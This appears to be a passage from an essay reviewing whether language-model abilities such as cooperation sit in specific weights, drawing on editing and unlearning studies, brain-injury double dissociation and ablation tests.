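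A simple method that was given the weights to change scored 0.915. It also leaked the fewest addresses after further training to bring them back, though for phone numbers and driver's licences the best ordinary method was equally resistant. Changing the wrong weights can therefore suppress information, but the information may be easier to recover.

Both Hase and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues studied facts, which have a clear right answer to change or delete. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most research on editing also studies facts, which leaves open whether its findings about location apply to anything else. Cooperation is a broad set of skills, and there may be no specific set of weights that holds it, as there is for an email address.

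### What the brain comparison supports

The logic of double dissociation comes from the study of brain injuries. The standard example, as in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is that damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. Brain imaging can add evidence from healthy people. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* combines such imaging with the case of JB, a patient with a selective deficit in short-term memory. It concludes that the system for briefly holding spoken words in mind is separate in both function and anatomy, but cautions that this may not be true of other abilities, such as processing meaning.

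Even in people, researchers dispute whether double dissociation reveals the structure of the mind. Nick Chater, who worked with Bullinaria on damaged networks, argues that it can't do so reliably by itself and that each case needs other evidence. According to *Systemic neuropsychology*, a double dissociation can also arise because the brain reorganises itself after an injury.

Removal tests are in some ways cleaner in language models than in people, so it makes sense to borrow the method from studies of brain injury. Patients differ from one another before their injuries, and no one can choose which tissue a stroke destroys. In a model, researchers can remove exactly the units they choose, restore them, and test another removal on an identical copy. The weights also stay fixed unless someone retrains the model, so any compensation has to come from parts that were already there.

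The idea of a brain region does not carry over to language models. A brain region is a piece of tissue with neighbours, a blood supply and roughly the same position in most people, whereas a weight matrix has no anatomy. The visual resemblance between SocialEval's maps and functional regions of the brain therefore adds no evidence.

A defender of SocialEval could rightly reply that units can specialise in different jobs even when they are mixed together. Medler and colleagues make a similar distinction between how a network's parts are connected and whether they specialise. Han and colleagues found that the units for formal, physical and social reasoning were largely different, though they were concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

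It is also plausible, as Han and colleagues suggest, that models specialise because separate units stop different computations from interfering with each other, both while the model processes a text and while it learns. A detective story, for example, may require logic, physics and an understanding of motives all at once. Saving energy would not explain the specialisation, because a language model, unlike a brain, saves nothing by leaving units inactive.

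It is less clear what this predicts for cooperation and emotional resilience. A character who keeps their temper to help a teammate shows both, so a model might benefit from representing them separately. But both abilities depend on the same information about the people and their conflict, and the model would gain little by computing it twice.
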